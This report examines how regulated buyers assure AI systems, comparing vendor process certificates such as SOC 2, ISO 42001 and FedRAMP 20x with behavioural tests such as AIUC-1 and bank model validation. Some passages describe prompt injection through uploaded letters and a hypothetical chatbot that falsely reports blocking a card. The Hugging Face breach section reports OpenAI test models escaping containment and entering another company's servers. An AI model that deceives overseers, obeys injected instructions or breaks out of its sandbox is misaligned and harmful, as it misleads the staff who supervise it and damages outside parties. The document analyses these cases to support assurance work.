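# Whether Banks, Insurers, Hospitals and Governments Check What AI Models Do or Only How Vendors Work

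## What an assurance check can look at

AI assurance means gathering evidence about an AI system so that people who did not build it can decide how much to rely on it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy a system is. The system's developer, a company that uses it, or an outside firm that sells assurance as a service can do this work.

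Banks, insurers, hospitals and government agencies particularly need assurance because they must answer to a supervisor or comply with procurement law when they buy AI. A regulated buyer usually reaches a model over the internet or inside another product. It does not see how the developer trained the model, who at the vendor can alter it, or the results of unpublished tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation, and rarely lets a reader judge whether the results generalize or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The buyer needs grounds for trusting both the vendor and the model, neither of which it can inspect, and evidence about one may not be evidence about the other.

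### Process evidence and behavioral testing

The word "assurance" covers very different activities. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new official term for artificial intelligence (it implies no level of capability). The framework groups testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit under assurance (OCC, 2026), so a bank could produce a lot of assurance paperwork before anyone had typed a question into the model.

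Process evidence covers how a vendor or buyer works, including its policies, security controls, data handling, documentation and governance. It is often an attestation, a signed statement by the vendor or an outside auditor that certain controls exist or work. Behavioral testing means running a model or application on chosen inputs and scoring what it outputs or does. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes much the same distinction, following the auditing researcher Jakob Mökander. It adds that a governance audit needs the audited company's cooperation, whereas an outsider can test a system's behavior without the provider's approval. A hospital with no leverage over a large developer can therefore still test the developer's model. The paper cites the EU AI Act as a law that requires governance audits, through its rules on data management, technical documentation and logs.

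Evidence about a vendor's process can be sound even if no one has examined how its model behaves. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes conventional audits of internal controls as checks on whether an organization has designed its rules appropriately and whether its staff follow them. Suppose a vendor requires two engineers to approve every change to its chatbot, and an auditor samples forty changes and finds two approvals for each. The finding is accurate, and it is useful because requiring two approvals makes a secret change less likely. But the chatbot may still quote last year's overdraft fee, because neither engineer asked it about fees and the audit did not cover them.

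A buyer who relies on a vendor's good process has to assume that careful organizations produce well-behaved systems, which is reasonable but largely untested. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built an assurance method that covers both process and outcomes, and tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency. They say they do not try to establish a causal link between the quality of a process and the outcomes of a system, which would take long studies across many fields. They treat process and outcomes as "complementary but incomplete" signals. Outcome evidence is incomplete because a good test score is of little use to a buyer who does not know whether the vendor has since replaced the model.

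### Robustness, misuse resistance and deception

A tester checking a model's behavior has to choose what to look for. One option is robustness, which means keeping to the intended behavior when inputs are unusual, noisy or hostile. If a bank customer asks about a card limit in a misspelled mix of English and Spanish, the model should give the same answer as it would to a neatly typed question. Hostile inputs include prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content that a model reads, such as an uploaded letter, and meant to make it act against its user or operator.

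Misuse resistance is how reliably a model and its safeguards withhold help from users who want to do harm. For example, someone might ask the bank's chatbot to draft a text message that appears to come from the fraud department and tricks the recipient into reading out a passcode. The chatbot should refuse, even when the user rewords the request for the fifth time. A model can handle misspelled questions well and still do badly on requests like this, so a robustness score cannot replace a misuse score.

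For a buyer's purposes, deception means that a model gives its users or overseers a false picture of facts, its actions or its aims. For example, a customer reports a lost card, and a bank's chatbot replies that it has blocked the card when it never sent the instruction. A tester can catch this by comparing the reply with the system's log, without settling what, if anything, the model intended. This is worse than most wrong answers because staff who supervise the chatbot may rely on its account of what it did.

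Written requirements cover these behaviors less thoroughly than they cover security. Brundage and colleagues compared company safety policies, two US state laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI against four categories of risk: intentional misuse, unintended behavior (including models that pursue the wrong goals), information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence. Only information security was fully covered in all three sets of texts. The company policies and state laws partly covered misuse and unintended behavior.

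### The base model and the deployed configuration

A buyer who has test results still has to ask whether they cover the base model, meaning the model as its developer released it, or the deployed configuration. Customers of a bank or a clinic almost always use the deployed configuration, which combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), documents it can search, tools it can operate, filters on inputs and outputs, and a set of permissions.

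A system prompt can make a very large difference to a model's safety test results. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that the same small language model for cybersecurity work passed a safety test 54.25% of the time without a system prompt and 93.00% of the time with a suitable one.

Additions can also make a model less safe. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared models with and without the ability to retrieve outside material. Safety scores dropped with retrieval on, and extra safety instructions did not reliably restore them. Among the Gemma models in the study, which ranged from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the larger ones generally scored better, but the drop appeared at every size. These models are small by current standards, so the exact figures are not a reliable guide to a commercial assistant in late 2026. Because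 one common addition raised safety and another lowered it, a buyer has no standard correction to apply to a base model's score.

Further training raises the same difficulty. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that when people modify a model that anyone may download, the new version does not automatically keep the original's safety properties. It proposes a checklist on which developers would state whether they evaluated safety again after each round of changes. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" as a general name for the mistake of judging a whole system from a test of one part. They add that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks because vendors keep adjusting models and the software around them. The OCC appears to share that concern. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory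 Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework recognizes that validating a system once may not be enough where model updates, prompts or changes by third parties alter its behavior.

### A bank buys an assistant

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a bank buys a customer-service assistant from a vendor that built it on another company's model. The bank's file contains a security audit report, a system card, a contract warranty and the results of the bank's own tests.

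The security audit report might be a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the vendor's controls. It might come with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The bank can learn from these documents whether the vendor restricts access to customer data and follows its own procedures, which is important because the assistant will handle account details. It can't learn from them whether the assistant gets the overdraft fee right.

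The system card is the model developer's published account of training, evaluations, risks and safeguards. It does contain behavioral evidence, perhaps on misuse and deception, but the developer chose what to include, and the evidence covers the model before the vendor added anything to it. The bank may also struggle to judge how good the tests were. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that system cards often left out details of the methods and sometimes did not name the outside evaluators.

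If a warranty promises that the assistant will perform substantially as its manual describes, and that the vendor will pay for losses if it does not, the bank knows that the vendor bears part of the cost of failure and can infer that it has some reason to be careful. But the bank does not know how often the assistant fails, and it cannot claim for errors it never notices. It also remains responsible to its customers. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), citing a law firm's reading of the OCC framework, reports that chatbots can give wrong answers about fees, interest rates and balances, and that a bank is still liable if its AI breaks the law. It also matters a great deal whether the contract requires the vendor to announce changes, because a vendor can switch the underlying model under a contract that predates the new one. The law firm Polsinelli raises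 this risk in PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* and advises banks to negotiate notice of material changes, audit rights and liability for errors that harm customers.

Only the bank's own tests, out of everything in the file, describe the assistant as it will be deployed. Suppose staff set it up as customers will use it and ask it 500 questions about fees and rates, and it answers 485 correctly. That 3% error rate would mean 3,000 wrong answers in every 100,000 conversations, which managers can weigh against the cost of human staff.

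The calculation holds only if customers ask the kinds of question that the staff thought of. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that the two may differ. Fee questions at least have checkable answers, but a conversation with a distressed customer is subjective and keeps changing. Automated tests work less well on such tasks, according to the NIST draft described in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). Small samples and models that recognize a test as a test raise further doubts. A test of 500 polite questions also doesn't cover the fraudster with his text message. The bank would miss the false report of a blocked card too, unless it let the assistant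 operate on dummy accounts and then read the logs.

### Two views of what supervisors should ask for

Many supervisors begin with process, for good reasons. Tests age quickly, so a rule that named a particular benchmark could be out of date before banks had finished complying with it. US bank regulators left generative AI out of their revised guidance on model risk in April 2026 because it was "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Some of the most important facts about a system also concern what it is permitted to do. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. An examiner can see that without running either system. Process questions can also reveal systems that no one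 would have thought to test. A vendor may have added AI to an old product in a routine update, which is one reason state examiners may ask for software inventories and records of recent changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*.

Critics of this approach argue that checking processes without testing the models only certifies paperwork. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification, and financial auditing as a field where auditors who focus on procedure risk missing systemic problems. They contrast these with penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack a computer system and combine small weaknesses rather than work through a list of requirements. The quality of the process inspectors may also be uncertain. The UK government values its domestic assurance market at over £1 billion and calls the quality of the services sold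 there "currently unclear".

The argument that tests go out of date is weaker than it first looks, because descriptions of a system also go out of date when the system changes. The natural remedy is to rerun the test whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change. A supervisor could require this through a rule about process, without naming a benchmark. The two camps would still disagree about whether anyone can say which score is good enough, and whether a supervisor should be the one to say it.

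Five questions, put to each regime in turn, show where it stands between these positions:

1. What does the check examine: documents, controls or outputs?
2. Who runs the test: the developer, the vendor, the buyer, an outside body or the supervisor?
3. On which configuration do they run it: the base model, the vendor's product or the system as the buyer uses it?
4. Is there a pass mark, and did someone fix it before the results came in?
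5. What follows from a bad result: a repair, a refused purchase, a penalty, or nothing?

The invented bank does fairly well on the first three. Its file covers documents, controls and outputs, and its own staff tested the assistant as customers will use it. It has no answer yet on the last two, because nobody decided beforehand whether 485 out of 500 was enough, or who could stop the launch if it was not.

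## Security certificates and FedRAMP authorization

The SOC 2 report and the ISO certificate in the bank's file are among the documents software vendors show buyers most often. Many vendors add a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an older standard for information security. Those that sell cloud services to the US government generally need authorization under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. Accountants, standards bodies and security officials designed these checks to assess organizations and computer systems, and vendors now show the results to buyers who also want to know how a model behaves.

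### SOC 2 and the ISO certificates

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm judges the vendor's controls against criteria that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes. An ISO certificate confirms that a company's management system meets the relevant standard, including its written policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular internal reviews. ISO writes the standards, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates, and national accreditation agencies check those bodies. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, three such agencies have accredited BSI to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

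| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | An accounting firm that the vendor hires | A certification body that the vendor hires | A certification body that the vendor hires |
| Against what | AICPA criteria for security, plus availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy if the vendor opts in | Requirements for managing information security, with a reference list of controls | Requirements for managing AI, with a reference list of controls |
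| Over what period | Type 1: a single date. Type 2: usually three to twelve months | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
| Does the auditor run the model? | No | No | No, but the auditor looks at how the vendor plans and records its own tests |

Processing integrity, a part of SOC 2 that vendors can leave out, comes fairly close to covering model behavior. It concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate and timely. That suits a payroll system, where staff can work out the right output in advance. For a chatbot, the auditor would still examine the vendor's controls, such as whether someone investigates reported errors.

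ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to checking what a model does, because its reference controls include one on verifying and validating AI systems. The vendor decides how to test, documents the method and keeps the records, and the auditor checks that it did so. Suppose a vendor plans to ask its chatbot twenty easy questions before each release. A good auditor might object that these questions do not match the risks the vendor has identified, but the auditor could make that criticism by reading the plan, without asking the chatbot anything. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser makes a similar distinction in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, writing that ISO 42001 targets the management system rather than what an AI agent does, and that SOC 2 leaves out risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection.

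Besides the auditor's opinion, a SOC 2 Type 2 report describes each control the auditor tested, how the auditor tested it, and any exceptions. A buyer who reads these details might learn, for example, that two of forty departed employees kept their access for a month, which the buyer would have had great difficulty discovering alone.

### FedRAMP before and after 20x

FedRAMP lets many federal agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. The White House Office of Management and Budget founded it in December 2011 to speed up the safe adoption of such services (Young, 2024, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*).

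On the older route, called Rev5, a provider must implement security controls from the fifth revision of a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The Moderate level requires more than 325 controls, in areas such as access management, encryption, incident response and continuous monitoring, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Procurement Sciences Achieves FedRAMP Moderate Authorization*. The provider must also hire an outside assessor and find an agency to sponsor it, which many providers never managed to do. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) reports that the resulting package can run to hundreds or thousands of pages.

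The program announced a replacement, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. It drops the sponsor requirement and replaces the long list of controls with Key Security Indicators, which describe security capabilities that a provider must demonstrate and, where possible, measure automatically. For example, where a provider on the older route might write a paragraph about how it closes the accounts of people who leave, a provider under 20x would be expected to show an automatic check that finds accounts still open. FedRAMP's reason, which could also apply to behavioral testing, is that continuous evidence of what is happening is "stronger than a policy saying it should happen." Providers must verify the condition of their machine-based systems at least once every three days, according to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026).

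So 20x relies much less on documents than the older route did, but it measures the security of the cloud service. The indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) fall under headings such as staff training, change management, network architecture, access, incident response, logging, recovery and supply chain risk. They do not cover what a model says or does. The closest is an indicator on automated testing and validation of changes throughout deployment, which FedRAMP links to older controls on managing configurations and fixing flaws. A provider could plausibly meet it with ordinary software tests, which check that a new version starts up, accepts logins and responds in good time, but not whether it invents a tax rule.

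Some of the indicators still help a buyer who is worried about the model's behavior. Providers must log and monitor changes to the service, which should leave a trace if a provider replaces the model. They must also limit each user, device and automated account to the resources it needs. If an agent follows hidden instructions in a letter and tries to fetch another citizen's records, it will fail as long as its account cannot open them. This limits the damage, but the agency would not learn how often the model follows such instructions.

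FedRAMP also says that it does not decide whether a service is "good enough" for every government use, and that its assessment should give agencies accurate information for their own decisions. This is sensible for security, because a public website and a medical records system need different protections. An agency that wanted a minimum standard of model behavior would have to set one itself or rely on contract terms, such as the clause that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has drafted for AI.

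The program finalized its rules for 20x in June 2026. The rules replace the low, moderate and high levels with certification classes A to D and become mandatory on 1 January 2027, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*. Rev5 remains available until 11 June 2027.

### The fast track for AI services

On 12 August 2025 the federal Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council asked FedRAMP to prioritize conversational AI, in a letter that GSA describes as urgent. FedRAMP did so six days later. FedRAMP (2025) lists five criteria for services meant for routine and repeated use by federal workers, and a service must meet all five to qualify for priority.

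The service must first offer enterprise features: single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, access based on a user's role, and real-time analytics. These help an agency control who uses a chatbot and see how much they use it. The analytics might show that staff keep abandoning conversations, but the criterion sets no standard for the chatbot's answers.

The second criterion is data separation and protection. The provider must guarantee that model information from training on a customer's data will not leave that customer's environment without permission. This is the only one of the five criteria that mentions a model, and it concerns where information goes. The guarantee is important to an agency whose staff will paste in unpublished documents.

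The third criterion is demand from at least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, or a recommendation from the CIO Council. The fourth is availability through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated government contracts. Both criteria are commercial, and strong demand from agencies might reflect good experience with a product or only that their staff already use it at home.

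Finally, the provider must be able to meet the 20x authorization requirements within two months, and those requirements include the security indicators. A service could therefore meet all five criteria without anyone testing whether it resists misuse, handles hostile inputs or reports its actions truthfully.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the only service on the published priority list, with a plan to complete the Low level by early November 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorization that covered both ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets agencies build the company's models into their own software. The API widens the gap between what assessors test and what agencies use. An agency might build a benefits assistant with its own prompt, documents and tools, and the platform's assessors could not have tested that assistant because it did not yet exist. OpenAI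 says that agencies' own policies and authorization decisions still apply.

More AI companies have followed. Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, became the first to earn a Class C certification under the full 2026 rules, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. Class C corresponds most closely to the old Moderate level. ChatGPT held a pilot version of it, and nearly 100 more products, some of them Anthropic's, had begun the process. Perplexity's announcement called the certification another step in its commitment to "accurate SI", but FedRAMP's security indicators do not measure accuracy.

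In FedRAMP's defense, its job is to assess security. A GSA official quoted in the 2025 announcement said only that the services had been vetted against FedRAMP's security standards. The risk is that a program manager later sees "certified" beside a chatbot's name and takes it as a judgment on the chatbot itself.

### AIUC-1, which does test the agent

A private certificate called AIUC-1 does include behavioral tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that choose actions and use tools to pursue a goal. The certificate has more than 50 controls, grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

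Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The vendor first chooses which agent to certify. AIUC then gathers policies and technical documents, looks for gaps, and helps the vendor close them. Next it runs adversarial tests on the agent in production, looking for invented facts, successful prompt injections, leaked data, unsafe tool use and harmful outputs. An outside auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. AIUC reviews the file and issues the certificate.

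In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The response gives the example of the risk that an agent issues an unauthorized refund. The controls might be a list of approved tools, a cap on transactions, a log of every tool call and human approval for sensitive actions. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorized actions and reach restricted data. This test could show whether the agent found a way around the cap, while the auditor of a management system could have confirmed that the cap was written down.

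AIUC-1 testing is repeated. Fieldguide (2026), announcing its own certificate, says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios and tests at least quarterly. LRQA, a certifier that works with AIUC, also says there are thousands each quarter. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs. All of these companies benefit if AIUC-1 is well regarded, but Zeltser gives a similar outline, with quarterly retests between annual audits.

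A vendor that replaces its model the week after a retest could run the new model for nearly three months before the next retest. AIUC seems aware of the general problem, since it told the Financial Stability Board that a change to the model version, system prompt, tools or permissions should trigger a targeted reassessment. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

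AIUC-1 covers robustness and at least part of misuse resistance. Schellman's list of tested risks does not name deception, although a test for invented facts might catch some of it. Schellman gives no minimum score for agents. Zeltser also warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society categories, where a tester would have to use judgment. These categories cover harmful outputs and help with cyberattacks, so a buyer who cares about misuse needs to see which requirements AIUC tested and which the vendor met with documentation alone.

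The certificate's main holders so far appear to be vendors rather than the banks and hospitals that buy from them. Fieldguide, which sells an AI platform to audit and advisory firms, already had an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. LRQA names the software companies UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters. Their customers would still have to ask which version of the agent AIUC tested, and with which tools attached. AIUC says in its submission that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a bank has configured and controlled its own deployment properly.

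AIUC earns money at several stages of certification. It writes the standard, helps vendors fix problems before testing, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, while the audit firms collect their own fees. Zack Korman, a critic of the scheme, argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step, according to Zeltser. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money when a certified agent fails. The reply has some force, but the incentive applies only to agents that AIUC insures and failures that lead to a claim. If a chatbot misled customers who never noticed, AIUC would lose no money. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns regulators that reliance on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence".

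### When the vendor pays the auditor

One company plays an unusual number of roles in AIUC-1, but the vendor chooses and pays the auditor under SOC 2 and the ISO standards too. An audit firm that finds many problems may lose the client to a firm that finds fewer. Zeltser says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. He compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings before 2008, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. Professional licensing and accreditation discourage lenient audits, since an accounting firm that signs a false report can lose its right to practice.

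A dispute over Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, bears on these worries but has not settled them. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them, and used firms that approved reports without real scrutiny. According to Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's commentary, the alleged conduct affected hundreds of customers, Delve disputed aspects of the claims, and the matter was still unfolding. The allegations do not establish that any particular report was false. The law firm suspects that such conduct is not the norm but concedes that nobody can tell how common it is.

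If the allegations prove true, companies that relied on flawed certificates may face liability and regulatory exposure, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). IANS suggests that buyers check which systems a report covers, when the auditor did the testing, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. It also suggests asking questions when dozens of companies all report no incidents. A procurement officer could do most of this in an afternoon, but none of it would reliably expose a well-made forgery.

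Government authorization also depends on honest disclosure. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft had not told the Defense Department that it used engineers based in China to maintain the department's cloud systems. Microsoft defended the program as closely monitored, then said it would stop the practice for Defense Department work. In a later article, ProPublica described a yearslong confrontation between Microsoft and FedRAMP over the company's government cloud. Microsoft acknowledged the confrontation and said it had provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible. The evidence about the engineers comes from press reporting and Microsoft's response, and the Defense Department was investigating when ProPublica wrote. That case concerned who had access to a system, which process checks are meant to establish.

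A buyer can test a model's behavior itself, but it can't redo an audit of the vendor. A bank that distrusts a vendor's score for resisting prompt injection can write fifty injections and try them. It can't check last year's access logs at the vendor's data center, so it mostly depends on the auditor's honesty for evidence about the vendor's processes.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models, one of them unreleased, could exploit software flaws, and had loosened their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which Nextgov summarizes, the models escaped a restricted test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers in search of material related to the test. The incident came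 from an internal OpenAI evaluation, as MeriTalk also reports, and not from a customer's product.

OpenAI's Moderate authorization was about three months old at the time. It covered ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform as cloud services for agencies, so an assessor could have found every indicator for those services in order without learning anything about the research environment where the test took place. Any SOC 2 report or ISO certificate scoped to a customer product has the same limit. AIUC-1 would not have covered the test either, since it applies to an agent that a vendor has chosen to certify, with its normal safeguards on.

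FedRAMP's indicators cover security measures relevant to the escape, including limits on inbound and outbound network traffic and reviews to make sure that an intruder who gets into one machine cannot easily move to others. Such checks might have made the escape harder if applied to OpenAI's research systems, though the models used a previously unknown flaw that no one could have patched. The indicators do not measure how far a model will go to complete a task. OpenAI's evaluation was a behavioral test, and it needed strong security to run safely. A buyer worried about such an escape would want evidence of how the developer contains its experiments. A product certificate does not provide that evidence, but outside audits of frontier developers might.

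FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded on 23 July, two days after OpenAI identified its models as the source. He said the incident had "unequivocally changed" cybersecurity. He said of companies that say they lack the resources to fix a known, exploitable flaw within days, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." Under FedRAMP's new rules, providers must begin reducing the risk from the most serious internet-facing flaws within two or four days, depending on the potential impact.

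His warning was about defense, a reasonable priority for someone who vets the security of cloud services, since similar models might attack them. Hugging Face said the intruder performed thousands of actions over a weekend, so a security team that waited for a Monday meeting would have missed the attack as it happened. In Nextgov's report, he does not call for developers to show how they contain their models or for tests of how those models behave. He announced no enforcement action, and in early November ChatGPT still held its pilot Class C certification.

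## Bank examiners and model risk guidance in the United States

American bank supervisors expected banks to check what their models did long before companies sold chatbots. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on the quantitative models that banks use to score loan applicants, price securities or flag suspicious payments. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It set the pattern for model risk management, the practice of keeping an inventory of models, validating each one and monitoring it in use. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with guidance that does not cover the newest kinds of AI.

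### Outcomes analysis under SR 11-7

Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts. Reviewers judged a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and data suited its purpose. A mortgage model built only on data from years of rising house prices would do badly on this part. In ongoing monitoring, the bank checked that staff still used the model as intended and that markets and customers had not changed so much that the model no longer suited them. In outcomes analysis, the bank compared the model's outputs with actual results.

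The regulators wanted reviewers who would find fault with banks' models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory guidance on model risk management* calls this "effective challenge" and describes it as critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to force changes.

Outcomes analysis was a strict behavioral test. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200, will default within a year. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 14. Suppose 300 borrowers actually default, about 7 standard deviations above the forecast. Chance alone would almost never produce that gap, so either the model is wrong or the borrowers did not default independently.

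Borrowers often don't default independently, because a recession pushes many of them into default at once. If the underlying default rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, that is a standard deviation of 50 defaults on 10,000 loans. The total standard deviation then rises to the square root of 14² + 50², or about 52. The 300 defaults are now less than 2 standard deviations above the forecast, which looks more like a bad year than a faulty model. The validator and the model's builder can disagree about which assumption is right, but both have to account for the number of defaults the bank recorded.

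The same data can reveal errors that don't show up in the total. Suppose the model gave half the borrowers a 1% risk of default and the other half a 3% risk, so the bank expected 50 defaults in the safer group and 150 in the riskier one. If each group has 100 defaults, the total matches the forecast, but the model has failed to distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones.

SR 11-7 applied the same principles to models that banks bought. Regulators expected a bank to obtain the vendor's test results, evidence of how the vendor built the model and a statement of the model's limits, and then to validate its own use of the model. If the vendor kept its code secret, regulators advised the bank to rely more on benchmarking, which compares the model with another one, and on sensitivity analysis, which changes an input to see how the output moves. For example, a bank could raise an applicant's income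 by 10% and check whether a purchased credit score moved in a sensible direction.

So the bank tested the model as it used it, and chose its own thresholds. Examiners generally reviewed that work without repeating it.

### Why a language model has no equivalent check

A loan default model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, and the bank eventually learns whether each borrower did. A bank that waits a year gets 10,000 results to compare with the model's estimates, without writing any test questions. With a chatbot, the bank usually gets no later evidence of whether an answer was correct. For example, a customer who is told the wrong overdraft fee may pay the real one without noticing. The bank therefore has to write the test questions and determine the correct answers itself, where that is possible.

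Conceptual soundness is also harder to judge. A reviewer could read the equation in an older credit model and question it if, for example, a higher income raised the predicted chance of default. With a language model, the bank usually cannot see the billions of internal values and could not interpret them if it did.

Testing can also miss rare failures. Suppose the bank tries 500 prompt injections on its assistant and the assistant resists them all. If those 500 are a random sample of the injections it will meet, the bank can be 95% confident, by a standard rule of thumb, that the true failure rate is below 3 in 500, or 0.6%. An assistant that meets 10,000 injections a year could still obey about 60 of them. Attackers also reword failed injections until one works, which breaks the random-sample assumption, so the real failure rate could be much higher.

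Parts of outcomes analysis still apply. The bank can check a reported card block against the system's log, much as it would look up whether a borrower defaulted. It can also count the answers that staff had to correct. But each check covers one behavior, and the bank has to decide how many checks it needs.

### The April 2026 replacement

The OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, issuing the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13 and SR 26-2 respectively. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition leaves out spreadsheet arithmetic and deterministic, rule-based software. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI.

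Little of substance seems to have changed for the default model. Management Solutions, a consultancy, reports in its *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* that the guidance keeps the three traditional components of validation, is more flexible about reviewers' independence, and strengthens expectations for vendor models. *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* adds that a bank should generally validate a model before using it, unless the business need is urgent and other controls compensate. Either the bank or an outside party may validate a vendor's model, and the bank should document any customization.

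The agencies did change how much weight the guidance carries. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. The OCC also uses $30 billion as its upper limit for a community bank. In October 2025 it had already promised not to give community banks negative feedback solely for how often or how broadly they validate their models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). The April bulletin extends the leniency to banks of all sizes. It sets no enforceable standards, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

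A bank's model for predicting card defaults falls under guidance with fifteen years of practice behind it, but that guidance does not cover the AI assistant that talks to cardholders. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that general supervisory material on third-party risk, technology and cybersecurity still applied to the assistant. But banks had very little guidance on what a federal regulator would count as a good test of a chatbot. The agencies said they would soon request information from the public on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

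### The OCC's framework for examiners

Less than seven months later the OCC, acting alone, addressed the excluded systems in Bulletin 2026-54 of 4 November 2026 and an accompanying framework. Mayer Brown calls the framework the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator. Its title is *Super Intelligence*, a term from Executive Order 14434, published in the Federal Register on 2 October. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed and approved the text.

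The framework is for examiners, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown notes that the wording is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. For the customer-service assistant in the bank's file, an examiner might look under Purpose for a written statement of what the assistant may do, and under Risk for an assessment of what happens if it goes wrong. Control covers safeguards such as human approval, privacy, cybersecurity and an adapted form of model risk management. The examiner would look under Oversight for a named executive accountable for the assistant, and under Resilience for a way to switch it off and keep serving customers. Assurance covers evidence that all these controls keep working.

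The OCC also sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets them out as follows, in slightly shortened form:

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with full or partial autonomy; high impact; hard to reverse | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in decisions while a human monitors; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; agent-initiated messages to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts |
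| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a human must approve; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
| 4: Low | No direct action; no exposure to customer or financial data; fully under human control | Internal productivity tools; general questions from employees |

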